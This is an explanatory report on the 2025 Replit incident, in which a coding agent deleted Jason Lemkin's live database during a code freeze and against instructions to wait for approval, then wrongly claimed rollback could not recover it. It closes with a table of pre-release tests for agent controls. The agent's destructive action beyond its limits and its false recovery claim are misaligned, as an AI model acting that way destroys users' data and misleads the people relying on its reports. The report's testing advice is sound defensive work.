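Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the agent had explicit typed instructions not to proceed without human approval. The incident also involved a wrong answer about recovery.

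The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands. Two days after revealing the deletion, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in tools like Replit, and that the agent had broken another one seconds later.

According to the agent's messages, rollback didn't support databases and the agent had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin still recovered the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it isn't clear how much work it took. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory guide already said a rollback would revert database changes.

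Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, and he didn't publish the full sequence of prompts. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

A language model can produce a confident answer about backups without checking whether any exist. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the answer had he known this. People shouldn't have to guess, because the interface can query the backup system directly and list the versions it holds.

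Recovery now depends on which database the agent has damaged. According to Replit's current documentation, a checkpoint rollback restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database. The live database has a separate history, which by default lets the user restore it to any second in the past seven days. After restoring, they can go back further but not forward again, so it helps to check the read-only preview first.

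This separation protects live data from a careless rollback. But to return the program and its live data to the same moment, a user must restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the program again. As with Claude Code's full rollback, the user should then tell the agent what went wrong.

### What to test before release

A developer would find several of these failures by using the control and then inspecting the files, logs and outside accounts. Feng and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could check whether interface controls behave as expected. The tests below are based on the incidents, and nobody has measured how many failures they would catch. Developers should run them on disposable files and accounts.

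| Symptom | Likely cause | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does something that a rule forbids | The rule is only an instruction, or the software doesn't check it for this kind of command | Attempt the forbidden action through every tool, including shell commands and helper agents, and confirm that the software blocks it |
| The agent can't do something the user has authorized | A hidden setting overrides the visible one | Try each permission setting in new and resumed sessions, and confirm that every refusal names its rule and offers a way to approve that one action |
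| The user's own edits vanish after a stop | The agent cleans up with a command that restores whole files | Leave unsaved edits in a file, stop the agent while it changes the same file, and compare the result |
| The agent's finished work vanishes after a stop | The stop button also triggers a rollback | Stop a long task near its end and confirm that all completed work remains |
| The agent carries on, or starts again at the next message | The command doesn't reach the running process, or the task stays in a queue | Stop a run from every supported device, send an unrelated message, and check that no old action resumes |
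| A retry makes the same change twice | One component reports an error after another has finished | Cut the connection just after a change takes effect, retry, and count the changes |
| A resumed session shows old work | The program skips records it can't read | Add an unreadable record, restart, and compare the screen with the saved transcript |
| A scheduled task runs past its limit | The program loses count, or doesn't check the limit before each run | Set a limit of three runs, restart the program after the second, and count the total |
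| The agent reports that recovery is impossible | The model answered without checking the backups | Delete a test database and restore it without the agent's help |
| People approve a dangerous command | They have seen too many harmless prompts | Show a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt early in a session and again after 50 others, and compare how many people reject it |
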